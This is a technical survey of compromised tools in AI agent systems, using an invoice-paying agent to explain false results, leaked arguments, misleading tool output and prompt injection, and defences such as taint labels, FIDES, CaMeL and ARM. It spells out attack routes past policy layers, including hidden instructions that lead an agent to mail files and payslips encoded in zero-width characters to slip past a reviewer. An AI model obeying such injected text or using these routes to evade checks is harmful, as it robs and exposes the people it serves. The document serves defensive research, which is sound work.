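# Compromised tools in AI agent systems: false results, leaked arguments and misleading output

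## What a tool body is and three ways it can fail its user

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading a file, querying a database, sending a message or paying a bill. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a request that names a function and supplies the values the function needs. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. A function that an agent can call this way is a tool. Many tools come from outside developers, who upload them to public platforms for others to install. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such platform, mcp.so, hosted more than 20,000 tools roughly a year after its launch.

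Hu and colleagues divide a tool into a name and description, an argument interface, an output schema and a code implementation. The tool body is the code that runs when the agent calls the tool. The other parts are the declaration, which the publisher writes and users and models can read. Nothing forces the body to match the declaration. A tool is compromised if its body departs from its declared behaviour, through malice or through a bug. A compromised tool can still have a valid digital signature. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* that a signature proves who published the exact bytes, but not what those bytes do.

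### One call, from proposal to result

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In MCP, the host is the application that holds the conversation and coordinates the model, and the server is the program that offers the tools. The host creates a client for each server to carry messages between the two.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is the current specification of a tool call. In this specification, the client asks the server for its tools and receives a name, a description and a schema for each. The schema is a machine-readable list of the fields and data types the tool accepts. The model reads these and proposes a call. In the specification's example, it proposes calling `get_weather` with "New York" as the location.

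The proposed call then goes to the policy layer, if there is one. A policy layer is software that runs between the agent and its tools, not inside them, and allows or refuses each call by fixed rules. The deployer, the party that chooses the tools and connects them to the agent, sets those rules. The layer in *LivePI* (2026) reads the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the session, among other inputs, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each proposed call against a policy written in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. In its benchmark, unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and guarded agents executed none. This is strong evidence about which calls reach the tools, but it doesn't show what a tool does once a call is permitted.

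Once the call passes, the body runs and the server returns text, a flag that marks errors and sometimes structured data. If the tool has an output schema, the client should check the structured data against it. This check covers only form, so if the schema requires a number for the temperature, any number will pass. The server also sets the error flag, so a compromised body can return a wrong answer with the flag set to "no error". The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but on a compromised server the compromised code would be responsible for doing so.

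| Party | What it has access to | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The user's request, tool descriptions, earlier outputs | The tool body |
| Policy layer | The proposed name and arguments, the session state, the returned output | Everything the body does between call and output |
| Tool body | The arguments, plus any files, credentials and network hosts its process can reach | The conversation, unless the arguments carry it |
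| User | Whatever the host displays, ideally the arguments before each call | The tool body, unless the source is available and someone reads it |

The Model Context Protocol is designed to limit what a tool body receives. The host keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the context it needs. However, Hu and colleagues note that a tool running on the user's machine inherits the agent's access to the file system, which often contains the agent's memory, its documents and the user's passwords. A tool body that never receives the current conversation may therefore still be able to open a file that summarises earlier ones.

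A deployer can learn more about a tool's body from several kinds of evidence. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a framework for deciding which tools to admit, uses descriptions, traces of real runs, mock runs and analysis of the source code. The description gives the tool's declared function, and the runs show its observed effects. Source analysis can also reveal behaviour that has not yet appeared in a run.

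### Local and remote bodies

Some tool bodies run on the user's computer and others on the publisher's servers. A local body is a program the user has downloaded, and the Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that it runs with the same privileges as the client. Aun and colleagues add that the host usually starts such a program once and keeps it running for the whole session, so a single process receives the inputs of every call it serves.

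A remote tool body cannot read the user's disk, but the arguments of every call leave the user's machine for a computer that the publisher controls, and one remote server typically serves many clients. The deployer can confine a local tool's process, which means limiting the files, programs and network hosts it can reach, but cannot confine a remote one. Hu and colleagues observe that static analysis of the code is impossible when the publisher offers only a black-box interface.

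*Why MCP security is different* explains that a remote operator can change a tool's description at any time without any action by the user, whereas a local package changes only when the user installs an update. The same is true of the code behind the description. An update gives the user a chance to check what changed, though the article adds that few people do.

### An agent that pays invoices

A company might use an agent with four tools to pay its suppliers. `read_invoice` opens a document and returns its contents. `lookup_account` receives the invoice, matches it to a supplier and returns that supplier's bank account. `pay` transfers an amount to an account, and `send_mail` sends a message with attachments. Only the body of `lookup_account` is compromised, and it can fail the company in three ways.

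A tool body can return a false result, meaning a well-formed output that is wrong. For example, an invoice for 4,800 euros arrives from a paper supplier, and `lookup_account` returns the attacker's account number in the right field, with the right length and valid check digits. The agent passes that number to `pay`. The payment appears legitimate to the policy layer because the amount matches the invoice and the designated tool supplied the account number.

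A tool body can leak its arguments by sending them to a party that should not have them. In this example, the account number is correct and the supplier gets its money, but the body also sends a copy of the invoice to a stranger's server. The output contains no trace of this. MCP's specification advises clients to show users the inputs before a call, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". That would not reveal this leak, because the user would see only the invoice being passed to `lookup_account`, as expected.

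The third failure is misleading output, which is written to change what the agent does next or what a later tool receives. The body might return the correct account followed by a sentence claiming that the auditors need last quarter's invoices mailed to a certain address. If the model complies, it calls `send_mail` and sends the invoices there. The output might instead target a later tool. Suppose `pay` accepts several accounts in one field, separated by semicolons, and pays the amount to each. If `lookup_account` returns the right account, a semicolon and a second account, and the model copies the string into that field, `pay` makes two transfers. A false account number also misdirects `pay`, but it does harm because the agent relies on it as a fact, whereas misleading output does harm through the way a model or a program processes it.

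A compromised body can also do other damage. Hu and colleagues list 13 malicious behaviours, including deleting or encrypting files, downloading further code and hijacking processors. These work through the privileges of the process and need neither the call's arguments nor its output. For a local tool, confining the process is the natural way to limit them.

### Poisoned descriptions and relayed text

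A poisoned description places the attack in text that the model reads before it calls any tool. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, stress that such text can shape the model's choices before any tool output exists. *ContextLeak* (2026) evaluates malicious descriptions by whether the target model selects the tool and how closely the argument it then supplies matches the data the attacker wants. In the invoice agent, a poisoned description of `lookup_account` might claim that the tool needs the whole mail correspondence with the supplier. A reader of that description could notice the demand, but a tool with a compromised body can have a description with nothing wrong in it.

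The other neighbouring case, indirect prompt injection, is an honest tool that relays an attacker's words. A fraudster sends an invoice with a hidden line asking for all customer records by mail, and `read_invoice` returns that line with the rest of the invoice. The tool body did what its publisher declared, so an audit of its code would find nothing to repair. The agent receives both this line and one written by a compromised `lookup_account` as text inside a tool result, so a defence that distrusts instructions in all tool output can treat them alike without knowing who wrote them. An honest tool may also relay a forged account number, but it does not leak its arguments by copying them to a stranger.

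### The failures in a formal framework

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give these distinctions a mathematical form. They describe the situation at step *t* by an execution context

C_t = (p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t, E_t, S_auth,t, G)

where p is the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} the trajectory (the sequence of actions and observations so far), M_t the agent's memory, E_t the state of the outside world, S_auth,t the set of authenticated sources, and G a graph of which source may access or influence which other. An action a_t is secure in that context when four properties hold:

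- *Task alignment*: the objective o₀ taken from the prompt is a permitted one, and the trajectory serves it, so that H_Tr(Tr_{t−1}, o₀) = 1.
- *Action alignment*: the action itself serves the objective, so that H_a(a_t, Tr_{t−1}, o₀) = 1.
- *Source authorisation*: every input that acted as an instruction came from an authenticated source, or else H_a = 1 all the same.
- *Data isolation*: for every source s of the data in the call and every destination s′, the graph G permits the flow from s to s′.

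H_Tr and H_a are oracles, ideal judges that specify what a real defence would have to approximate.

In the framework, an attack counts as indirect prompt injection only if an unauthenticated source caused the action and H_a = 0, meaning the action does not serve the user's objective. Siu and colleagues class a compromised tool body separately, as malicious tool exploitation, and illustrate it with a shopping agent. The agent calls `place_order` with legitimate arguments, and H_a = 1 because the call serves the user's objective. The tampered implementation sends the goods to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation. This confirmation enters the trajectory as an ordinary observation, so the agent continues as if the order had been placed correctly. Siu and colleagues conclude that the attack appears as a failure of task alignment, detectable through H_Tr, and that the framework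 needs no special property for tools.

That analysis argues convincingly that every check on the call can succeed while the user is robbed. Its claim about detection is weaker because H_Tr takes only the trajectory and the objective as inputs. If an honest `place_order` would have returned the same confirmation, the honest and fraudulent runs have identical trajectories up to that point, and any function of the trajectory gives both the same verdict. Even a perfect judge can't detect the fraud until an observation contradicts the confirmation, such as a courier's record with the wrong address.

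The same limit applies to the invoice agent. Paying the attacker's account looks aligned with the objective because the only evidence about the account is the false result. The formula doesn't require source authorisation when H_a = 1, so the account number's doubtful origin alone never makes the payment insecure. With argument leakage, the isolation check covers the permitted flow from the company to `lookup_account`, but the tool body makes the onward copy, which is not an action of the agent. The framework works best on the instruction to mail files, because the agent must take a further step, for which H_a(`send_mail`) = 0, and the violation is visible before the mail leaves.

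### Bugs and attacks

None of the three failures requires an attacker. An outdated supplier register returns the wrong account, an error-reporting library sends the full arguments of a failed call to an outside logging service, or a careless join of two database fields produces the string with two accounts. In each case the agent can receive exactly what it would have received from an attacker, so it cannot tell from the output whether the failure was deliberate. The MCP security guidance lists both attackers and bugs as causes of irrecoverable data loss.

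Unlike an attacker, a bug does not adapt. Suppose `lookup_account` mismatches one invoice in 500 at random. A test of 2,000 random invoices then has about a 98 per cent chance of finding the fault, and the error rate in testing is a fair guide to the error rate in use. Aun and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the defence, can issue any number of updates, and can write code that lies dormant or responds only to certain content, while the tool performs its advertised function well enough to pass functional tests. Such a body might return correct accounts until an invoice exceeds 50,000 euros. If the same 2,000 trials used only smaller invoices, they would find no errors and would not show how the tool handles larger ones. A good test record is therefore much weaker evidence against attacks than against bugs, whereas a limit that holds whatever the body does applies equally to both.

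### The vocabulary of labels

One family of such limits works on the data, without anyone having to read the code. A taint label is a mark on a value that records how far its origin is trusted (integrity) or who may see it (confidentiality). The account number from `lookup_account` might have the integrity label "untrusted", and the invoice might have the confidentiality label "finance". Separate rules determine how labels pass from one value to the next.

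Labels matter at sinks, the places where a value has an effect or leaves the system. Examples are the account field of `pay` and the recipient field and attachments of `send_mail`. Clearance is the set of confidentiality labels that a tool, a host or a person may receive. In an example from Aun and colleagues, an outside text-recognition service has clearance for finance data, so it may receive an invoice but not a salary sheet with the label "hr". In their design, the deployer's policy assigns labels and clearances. The tool's publisher never does, because an attacker who could set them would declare the tool trustworthy.

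Strict rules would stop the invoice agent, because every account number it pays comes from a tool. The solution is endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted, usually after a check. A clerk might ring the supplier on the number in the original contract, compare the account numbers and release the payment if they match. An endorsement's value depends on how independent the check is, because a second call to `lookup_account` would return the attacker's number again.

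## How labels on output limit a tool whatever its code does

A deployer who cannot read a tool's code can still control where the tool's output goes. Information-flow control, a branch of computer security, does this by attaching taint labels to data and checking them at sinks, the points where the data would be used or sent out. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues adapted the method to agents that call tools.

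### The order, the rule and the check

Integrity labels need an order. The simplest has two levels, untrusted below trusted, written U < T. Let t(v) be the label of a value v, and λ(f) the label that the deployer gives to a tool f. Three rules then apply:

- *Output*: a call to f with arguments a₁, …, aₙ returns a result r with t(r) = min(λ(f), t(a₁), …, t(aₙ)).
- *Derivation*: a value w computed from v₁, …, vₖ has t(w) = min(t(v₁), …, t(vₖ)).
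- *Sink*: each argument i of a sensitive tool g has a threshold θ(g, i), and the policy layer allows the call only if t(aᵢ) ≥ θ(g, i) for every i.

The decision to make a call also has a label, which is the lowest label among the values the model had read when it proposed the call. A sink can have a threshold for the decision as well as for the arguments.

Costa and colleagues reverse the order, putting untrusted at the top, so that one operation can combine integrity and confidentiality labels. The outcome for integrity is the same. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) uses five levels, from lowest to highest: tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, user input and system instructions. Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) keeps a graph of which data fed which call, gives each proposed call the lowest level among all its ancestors, and by default refuses a sensitive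 call whose level is below "trusted tool output".

Taking the minimum over all ancestors matters because a value can pass through uncompromised tools. In one of Chinaei's scenarios, an email asks for a transfer of $50,000, a formatting tool summarizes it, and the agent tries to mail the summary to the finance department. A check on the last tool alone would find nothing wrong, but ARM follows the graph back to the email and blocks the message.

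### Why the guarantee holds for any body

Suppose the deployer gives f the label U. Then no value derived from its result r can fill an argument with threshold T, whatever the body of f returns, unless someone endorses the value on the way. The proof is by induction on the number of steps from r. The result r has the label U, because any minimum that includes U is U. If every value within k steps of r has the label U, then a value k + 1 steps away takes at least one of them as input, so its label is also U. The policy layer refuses the call at the sink because U < T.

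These formulas don't use the content of r, so the label is U whether the tool's code returns a correct account number, a forged one or an assurance that the output is trustworthy. The proof still holds if the publisher replaces the code.

The proof depends on who attaches the label. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, the label sits in a metadata field of the tool's result. In their experiments, wrapper functions they wrote around the tools filled in that field. If a deployer let an outside server fill it in, a compromised body could write "trusted" there, and the induction would fail at its first step. Costa and colleagues assume an adversary who tampers with the data that tools read, not one who controls a tool's body, and they trust the tool descriptions and the rest of the agent's configuration. Their method therefore extends to a hostile body only if the runtime derives the label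 from the tool's identity, where the body cannot change it.

The tool's code must also be unable to alter labels or bypass the check. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) describe a policy language whose core checks each call with functions they proved correct in Lean. They require that nobody can modify the monitor or the path from the monitor to the tool, and they acknowledge that their Python boundary does not isolate arbitrary Python code. Hostile tool code loaded into the same Python process might rewrite the labels, so a deployer should run the tool in a separate process.

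### The invoice agent under two labellings

Suppose the company gives `lookup_account` the label "untrusted". Its policy requires trusted values for the account and amount in `pay` and for the recipient in `send_mail`. The text of a mail may be untrusted. A clerk asks the agent to pay the paper supplier's invoice, and the run goes as follows:

1. The clerk's request is trusted. `read_invoice` returns the invoice with the label "untrusted", because an outsider wrote it.
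2. The agent passes the invoice to `lookup_account`. This call has no integrity threshold, so the policy layer allows it. The compromised body returns the attacker's account number, and the runtime labels it "untrusted".
3. The agent proposes `pay` with that number. The account falls below its threshold, so the policy layer refuses the call or holds it for approval. The string with two accounts and a semicolon would meet the same refusal.
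4. If the output also asks the agent to mail old invoices to some auditors, the agent may propose `send_mail`. The recipient comes from untrusted text, and the policy layer refuses again.

In step 3, an approval must also cover the amount, because the amount comes from the invoice. The refusal would have been the same if `lookup_account` had returned the correct account, because the rule depends on where the account came from, not on whether it is correct.

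Suppose the deployer regards `lookup_account` as the company's authoritative register. Setting λ to T is not enough to let payments through, because the invoice is an argument and lowers the minimum to U. The deployer needs a rule that marks the result as trusted whatever the arguments were. Agenra has rules called transforms that can set an output's trust directly. With this rule in place, the attacker's account number is labelled T, `pay` accepts it, and the money goes to the attacker without any check failing.

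Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge this case. In their running example, an agent must email Alice the public part of a private report once. The policy reserves an address slot that only one designated directory lookup may fill, and it permits mail only to the address in that slot. A compromised directory can supply the wrong address even when the monitor enforces this rule correctly. Agenra cancels the slot if a later lookup returns a conflicting address, but a directory that returns the same false address every time causes no conflict. The other rules still limit what the attacker receives to one copy of the public summary, because the mail body must come from a tool that removes the private fields and the policy allows only one attempt.

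A trusted label is therefore the deployer's statement about a source. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of execution records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the related point that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. A record of where the account number came from is not evidence that the account belongs to the supplier.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

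Refusing one argument helps little if the same output can still lead the model to make other calls. Two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, keep untrusted output away from the model that plans.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, derives the sequence of steps and the movement of data from the user's request. Chinaei describes its strength as prevention by architecture, because tool output cannot steer execution. In the invoice agent, CaMeL would set the plan "read, look up, pay" before `lookup_account` ran, so a sentence in that tool's output could not add a call to `send_mail`.

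With FIDES, the model still chooses one step at a time, as in the usual loop, but it doesn't see everything the tools return. The conversation starts with the label "trusted". When a tool returns a value with a lower label, FIDES stores the value in a variable and shows the model only a name, such as `#lookup_account_0`. The model can pass this name to a later tool, and FIDES substitutes the real value, with its label, just before the policy check. The sentence about the auditors stays in the variable, so the planning model never reads it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as a component of the company's Agent Framework. Microsoft's documentation for the framework lists it as experimental.

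Protecting the plan is not enough for either design to stop a false result. Costa and colleagues discuss a policy that treats a call as safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs, even when the arguments hold untrusted data. That policy allows `pay(account=#lookup_account_0)` because the decision to pay is trusted and the policy does not check the account. Their stricter policy for consequential actions also requires every argument to be trusted, so it would block the payment. The looser policy is deliberate, since an agent needs it to forward emails or summarise web pages. Costa and colleagues also assume policies that do not check arguments when they estimate what FIDES could achieve with an ideal model.

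The looser version is the wrong choice for payments. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) list attacker-supplied values for sensitive financial parameters as a separate attack from injected instructions. Even if FIDES stops every injected instruction, a deployer can still lose money to an attacker-supplied account number if the policy for `pay` leaves out the account field.

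### After a model has read a tainted value

Some tasks require the model to read untrusted data. For example, an agent told to create a calendar entry if an email requests a meeting has to read the email. Once a model has read a value, there is no simple rule for telling which parts of its later output depend on that value.

In FIDES, the model can open a variable with a tool called `inspect`, but the whole conversation then takes the label of the variable's contents, and so does every call the model proposes afterwards. If the planning model opens `#lookup_account_0`, FIDES treats its next payment as an untrusted decision as a precaution, even if the model ignored what it read. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict alternative that estimates which messages shaped an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, though its labels are only as reliable as the estimate.

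In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that CaMeL loses a value's taint markers once the value enters the model's conversation as ordinary language. They are concerned with conversations of several turns, where the answer to one request is part of the context for the next. Labelling the conversation itself, as FIDES does, avoids the loss but leaves the agent with fewer permitted actions.

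ARM depends on its graph instead. With each proposed call, its algorithm receives a list of the data items used to produce that call. Chinaei defines a call with no data among its ancestors as having the highest level of trust, the same as system instructions. If the integration failed to record that the model had copied an account number from `lookup_account`, ARM would therefore give the payment the same trust as an instruction from the operator. FIDES would be safer in this case, because the conversation's label would already have been lowered when the model read the number.

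A refusal can also pass information to the model. Suppose misleading output leads the agent to try to open a protected password file. The policy layer refuses, but the error reads "permission denied" rather than "file not found", which reveals that the file exists. The agent can then mail that fact to the attacker. Because no tool returned the fact, it carries no label. Chinaei calls this pattern causality laundering. ARM records the refused call in its graph, links it to the next call, and blocks a call that such a link reaches.

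In Chinaei's test, ARM blocked all three prepared attacks. A simple comparison system, which checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, missed all three. Each attack tested one ARM feature that the simple system lacked, so the result confirms that those features work as designed. The test did not measure how often ARM blocks an innocent call that follows a refusal, and Chinaei acknowledges that ARM may miss an attack spread over several later calls.

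### Labels for single fields and for unlabelled tools

One label for a whole result is often too coarse. A contact record may hold a name the company entered and an email address an outsider supplied. ARM lets the integrator, the person who connects the tool, give each field its own trust level, so the agent can use the name freely but not send mail to the address. Chinaei notes that this adds nothing if the integrator leaves every field at the level of the whole record.

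Field labels suit an uncompromised tool that relays data of mixed origin. They are a risk when the tool's body is compromised, because the same code writes every field. An integrator who marks the supplier's name as trusted and the account as untrusted assumes that the body does not falsify names.

In one task from the FIDES experiments, an agent had to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. Amounts and dates were labeled "trusted", while subject lines were hidden from the model in variables. The model judged a transaction suspicious by its large amount alone and changed the password. Costa and colleagues point out that this broke no policy, since the model had read only trusted fields. A compromised transaction tool could have caused the same password change by inventing the amount.

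New tools often arrive with no label. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) treats "unknown" as a separate state, with no fixed place between trusted and untrusted. Data from an unlabelled `lookup_account` can move through intermediate steps. When it reaches a sink that needs a definite label, APPA assigns one by running a cast, a procedure the deployer has registered for that source. Each cast has a ceiling on the trust it may grant. If no cast applies or the cast fails, APPA refuses the call.

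This arrangement lets a company start before it has labelled every tool. A missing label leads to a refusal, whereas a missing link in ARM would lead to trust. The casts need care because the safety proof assumes that each one assigns a label at least as strict as a complete labelling would. Kravchenko and colleagues also exclude malformed tool implementations from their formal scope. A cast that marked any well-formed account number as trusted would stay within a ceiling of "trusted" and still let the attacker's account through.

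### Checking with types before the code runs

Odersky and colleagues move the check from run time to compile time. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes short programs in Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly. Access to a file, a command or a network host requires a capability, a program value that grants the access. The compiler records in each type which capabilities a piece of code can use and rejects code that uses one it has not declared. Secret data is wrapped in a type called `Classified`. A program may apply a function to the wrapped data only if the function is pure, meaning here that it holds no capability and so cannot write a file or contact a server. Because the text never appears unwrapped in the planning model's conversation, it cannot lose its marker there.

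How much this restricts a tool's code depends on whether the compiler checks that code. TACIT treats the compiler, the runtime and its own library of capabilities as trusted. Library authors can mark a module `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from the restrictions and makes them responsible for proving it harmless. The guarantee does not cover external processes, which Odersky and colleagues advise running in a sandbox.

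If the publisher wrote `lookup_account` in the checked subset and the function held no network capability, it could not copy the invoice to a stranger's server. The types would not stop the copy if the function ran on the publisher's server or sat in an `@assumeSafe` module that hid a network connection. In every case the function could return a false account, because a false number also fits the type `Account`. Odersky and colleagues explicitly exclude correctness of results from their goals.

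In tests of TACIT with two models, in 131 trials each, no secret reached the agent's output while the wrapper was in use. Without it, no secret leaked in 98.5 per cent of trials with one model and 91.6 per cent with the other. The attacks came from hostile prompts and injected text. The results are good evidence about code that an agent writes, but the tests did not include a hostile library.

### When everything becomes tainted

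The main practical objection to labels is that trust can only fall. Almost every useful tool returns data from outside, and once the agent reads it, the policy layer refuses every action that matters. Kravchenko and colleagues prove a version of this. In their system, each new value leaves the conversation's label unchanged or makes it more restrictive, so if a call fails because the label is too low, reading more data cannot make it succeed.

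Costa and colleagues measured how much these limits reduce task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The figures below are the percentages of tasks that agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed when no one attacked them.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
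| Plain agent, policy enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policy enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The objection holds for the plain agent, which lost more than half of its banking tasks and over three quarters of its Slack tasks. Hiding values in variables recovered much of the loss, except in travel, where most tools could run in an untrusted conversation anyway and the variables confused the model. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES from 41 to 68 per cent on the travel tasks. Better models will not remove all the refusals, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

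Costa and colleagues reviewed the cases by hand and found no genuine successful attack on any of their agents when policies were enforced. They had labelled as untrusted every field that an attack in the benchmark used. A deployer doesn't know in advance which fields an attack will use, so the result measures enforcement under correct labels but not how often people would assign those labels correctly.

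Kravchenko and colleagues address the problem of the stranded agent by having a copy of it read the untrusted material. The copy, called a child branch, starts with the conversation so far and returns an answer in a form that the parent fixed beforehand. The form may allow a yes or no, a bounded number or an item from a closed list, but no free text. The parent then discards the rest of the branch. When a call fails, APPA also reports which approvals or other steps could allow it.

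On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office scenarios, an agent with child branches and suggested remedies completed 88 per cent of 200 runs. It completed 56.5 per cent without child branches and 35 per cent without suggested remedies. No attack succeeded against any of these versions. In these scenarios, the agent could therefore recover most of the lost work without giving up the sink checks. The recovery depended on steps that the deployer had registered in advance, several of which raise trust.

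### Endorsement and how it fails

The invoice agent cannot pay without endorsement. If a check c accepts a value v, the runtime gives v the label T. This changes the guarantee from "no value from `lookup_account` reaches `pay`" to "no value from `lookup_account` reaches `pay` unless c accepted it". How much protection remains depends on which false values c accepts.

A good check for the company would use a file of supplier accounts that staff confirmed when they signed each contract. The policy layer endorses an account if it matches the file's entry for the supplier on the invoice, and sends everything else to a clerk. Most payments go to known suppliers, so the agent can still make them without a clerk. To divert one to an outside account, the attacker would have to corrupt the confirmed file as well as the tool. If `lookup_account` can write to that file, the two sources are no longer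 independent and the check gives little protection.

Checking only the format is much weaker, because it endorses an attacker's account number if the number is well formed. Costa and colleagues propose a subtler version, in which a separate model with no tools reads the untrusted value and answers in a narrow type, such as a yes or no or a choice from a fixed list. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among 40 suppliers carries log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. That leaves little room for an injected instruction, and a policy may accept such an answer in a sensitive action.

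The amount of information in an answer is a poor measure of the harm it can do if false. If the question is "Has the manager approved this invoice?", one false bit releases the whole payment. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a manipulated child branch can still choose a false value that the form allows, and they let the deployer decide whether to treat such a value as trusted. Narrow types work best when every permitted answer is tolerable. For example, if the answer must be one of 40 confirmed suppliers and the attacker is not among them, a false answer can at worst send the payment to the wrong supplier.

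Endorsement can also cover more than intended. In *Agenra*'s report task, the policy requires the mail body to come from the tool that strips private fields. Shivakumar and colleagues found that an agent could satisfy this rule by running that tool on an attacker's text from another source. The monitor accepted the output because it came directly from the required tool, and this used up the only permitted release. A second rule, which specified where the tool's input had to come from, blocked this and still allowed all six legitimate orders of steps.

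How long an approval lasts also matters. A clerk who confirms one account number has learned nothing about the next one, so an approval that raised the trust of `lookup_account` for the rest of the day would let later false accounts through. APPA ties each approval to the exact call and leaves all labels unchanged. Agenra's optional approvals also work once, for one exact call. The monitor rejects an edited summary sent under an old approval, and even an identical summary that the agent has computed again.

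Agenra's monitor checks that an approval exists and that nobody has used it, but cannot check whether the reviewer judged correctly. Chinaei leaves endorsement as an open problem in ARM, but requires that whatever raises a value's trust be outside the language model's control, so the system cannot rely on asking the agent whether the account looks genuine. A human reviewer also needs independent information, so the approval screen must not take "the account on file" from `lookup_account`.

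## What labels on output cannot cover

A label on a tool's output takes effect only when a later call uses that output. It does not restrict what the tool does before it returns, or what it does through any channel other than its output. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the same difficulty for a customer who runs someone else's program, a "service", on private data. Even if the operating system blocks all unauthorised access, the service can harm the customer in two ways. It may not perform as advertised, or it may leak the customer's input to the service's owner.

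Lampson observed that wrong outputs at least leave the customer with evidence for a claim, while a leak usually leaves no sign. He saw no general technical remedy for wrong outputs other than certifying the program. He was more hopeful about leaks, and he used the term "confinement problem" for the problem of running an arbitrary program so that it can pass information only to its caller.

### Arguments leak before any output exists

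When the compromised `lookup_account` copies an invoice to a stranger's server, the leak doesn't pass through the result, so no label or threshold for the result can prevent it. The policy layer can prevent the leak only at or before the call.

The deployer can therefore treat the tool as a sink. Let the confidentiality label ℓ(v) of a value be a set of tags, such as {finance} or {hr}, with the empty set ∅ for public data, and let c(f) be the clearance of tool f. The policy layer allows a call with arguments a₁, …, aₙ only if

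ℓ(a₁) ∪ … ∪ ℓ(aₙ) ⊆ c(f).

*SPA* (2026), an information-flow design for agents that persist across requests, runs a check of this kind before each tool step and stops the call if any argument fails. APPA, by Kravchenko and colleagues, lets the deployer give a tool a similar condition on the permitted audience.

A tool's clearance c(f) should depend on who could receive the data, regardless of the tool's purpose. A remote `lookup_account` delivers every argument to its publisher, so c(f) should contain only tags for data that the company would let the publisher see. If the deployer has confined a local tool to the hosts d₁, …, dₘ, the safe choice is the intersection c(d₁) ∩ … ∩ c(dₘ), because a compromised body may send any argument to any of those hosts.

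Clearance does not protect data the tool needs. `lookup_account` must have clearance for finance data or it could never receive an invoice. The company can still limit the loss by sending the tool less data. The supplier's name and tax number are enough to find an account. If they leak, the attacker learns that the company buys from this supplier but sees no prices or delivery addresses. Lampson likewise expected a cautious customer to grant access only to the items the service needs.

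Agents tend to send more than that. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) cites a finding that 36.9 per cent of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's GPTs had at least one loosely defined text field, such as "notes" or "context". A model can put almost anything in such a field and still satisfy the schema. ArguShield is a filter between the model and the tool. It splits a proposed call into individual values and either sends each one, removes it, or holds it until the user confirms. It chooses by applying fixed rules to where the value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether this receiver should have it.

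Fu and Fu tested the filter with four models on 120 synthetic travel, shopping and healthcare tasks. The filter cut the rate of unauthorised releases from 84 to 9 per cent on standard tasks and from 76 to 6 per cent on high-risk ones. A privacy instruction in the prompt prevented at least as many releases, but the agents then completed only 48 to 87 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the task set. With the filter, they completed 93 to 100 per cent. These filter results are for a simulated user who approved every confirmation request. When the user refused them all, average completion was still about 93 per cent.

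A filter of this kind can protect only the private data it recognises. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes one that removes unneeded private details or replaces them with more general ones. Its classifier found between 43 and 70 per cent of the private items, depending on the category. Fu and Fu also point out that their filter cannot retract anything after release. Small disclosures also add up. A few hundred lookups by name and tax number would give the attacker the company's list of suppliers.

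### A tool that remembers earlier calls

Confidentiality labels also apply to results, so that a summary of a payslip doesn't end up in a public mail. The usual rule gives the result r of a call the union of the labels of its inputs:

ℓ(r) = ℓ(a₁) ∪ … ∪ ℓ(aₙ).

The rule is correct if the reply depends only on the current call. Lampson listed memory first among the leaks because a service with memory can collect data and give it to its owner when the owner calls. He therefore required a confined program to keep nothing between calls. Most MCP servers don't meet this requirement, because a local one usually runs for a whole session and a remote one can keep whatever its publisher wants.

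Suppose `read_invoice` is now the compromised tool, and the staff also use it to open other documents. The agent makes two calls:

| Call | Input | What the body returns | Label from this call's inputs | Label from all inputs so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A payslip, {hr} | The payslip | {hr} | {hr} |
| 2 | A press release, ∅ | The press release with the payslip hidden in it | ∅ | {hr} |

The agent then mails the press release to a newspaper. Under the usual rule the text has the label ∅, so the policy layer allows the mail and the payslip leaves the company. The body can encode the payslip in zero-width characters, so a clerk who reads the text before approving the mail would not notice it.

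Aun and colleagues reproduced this failure in CaMeL's reference interpreter. A tool with memory repeated a private email in its second reply, the interpreter labelled the reply public, and the policy allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient. The same policy blocked the agent from sending the email directly. The attack works only if the deployer has declared the tool free of side effects, because CaMeL's default policy blocks the first call to an undeclared tool. This is a modest obstacle, since the deployer has to rely on the publisher's word when making that declaration. A label on the whole conversation, as in FIDES, would stop the mail to the newspaper if the planning model had read the payslip in that conversation, but not if the payslip had stayed in a variable or a colleague had opened it in a separate session on the same server.

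### Invocation purity and its two failures

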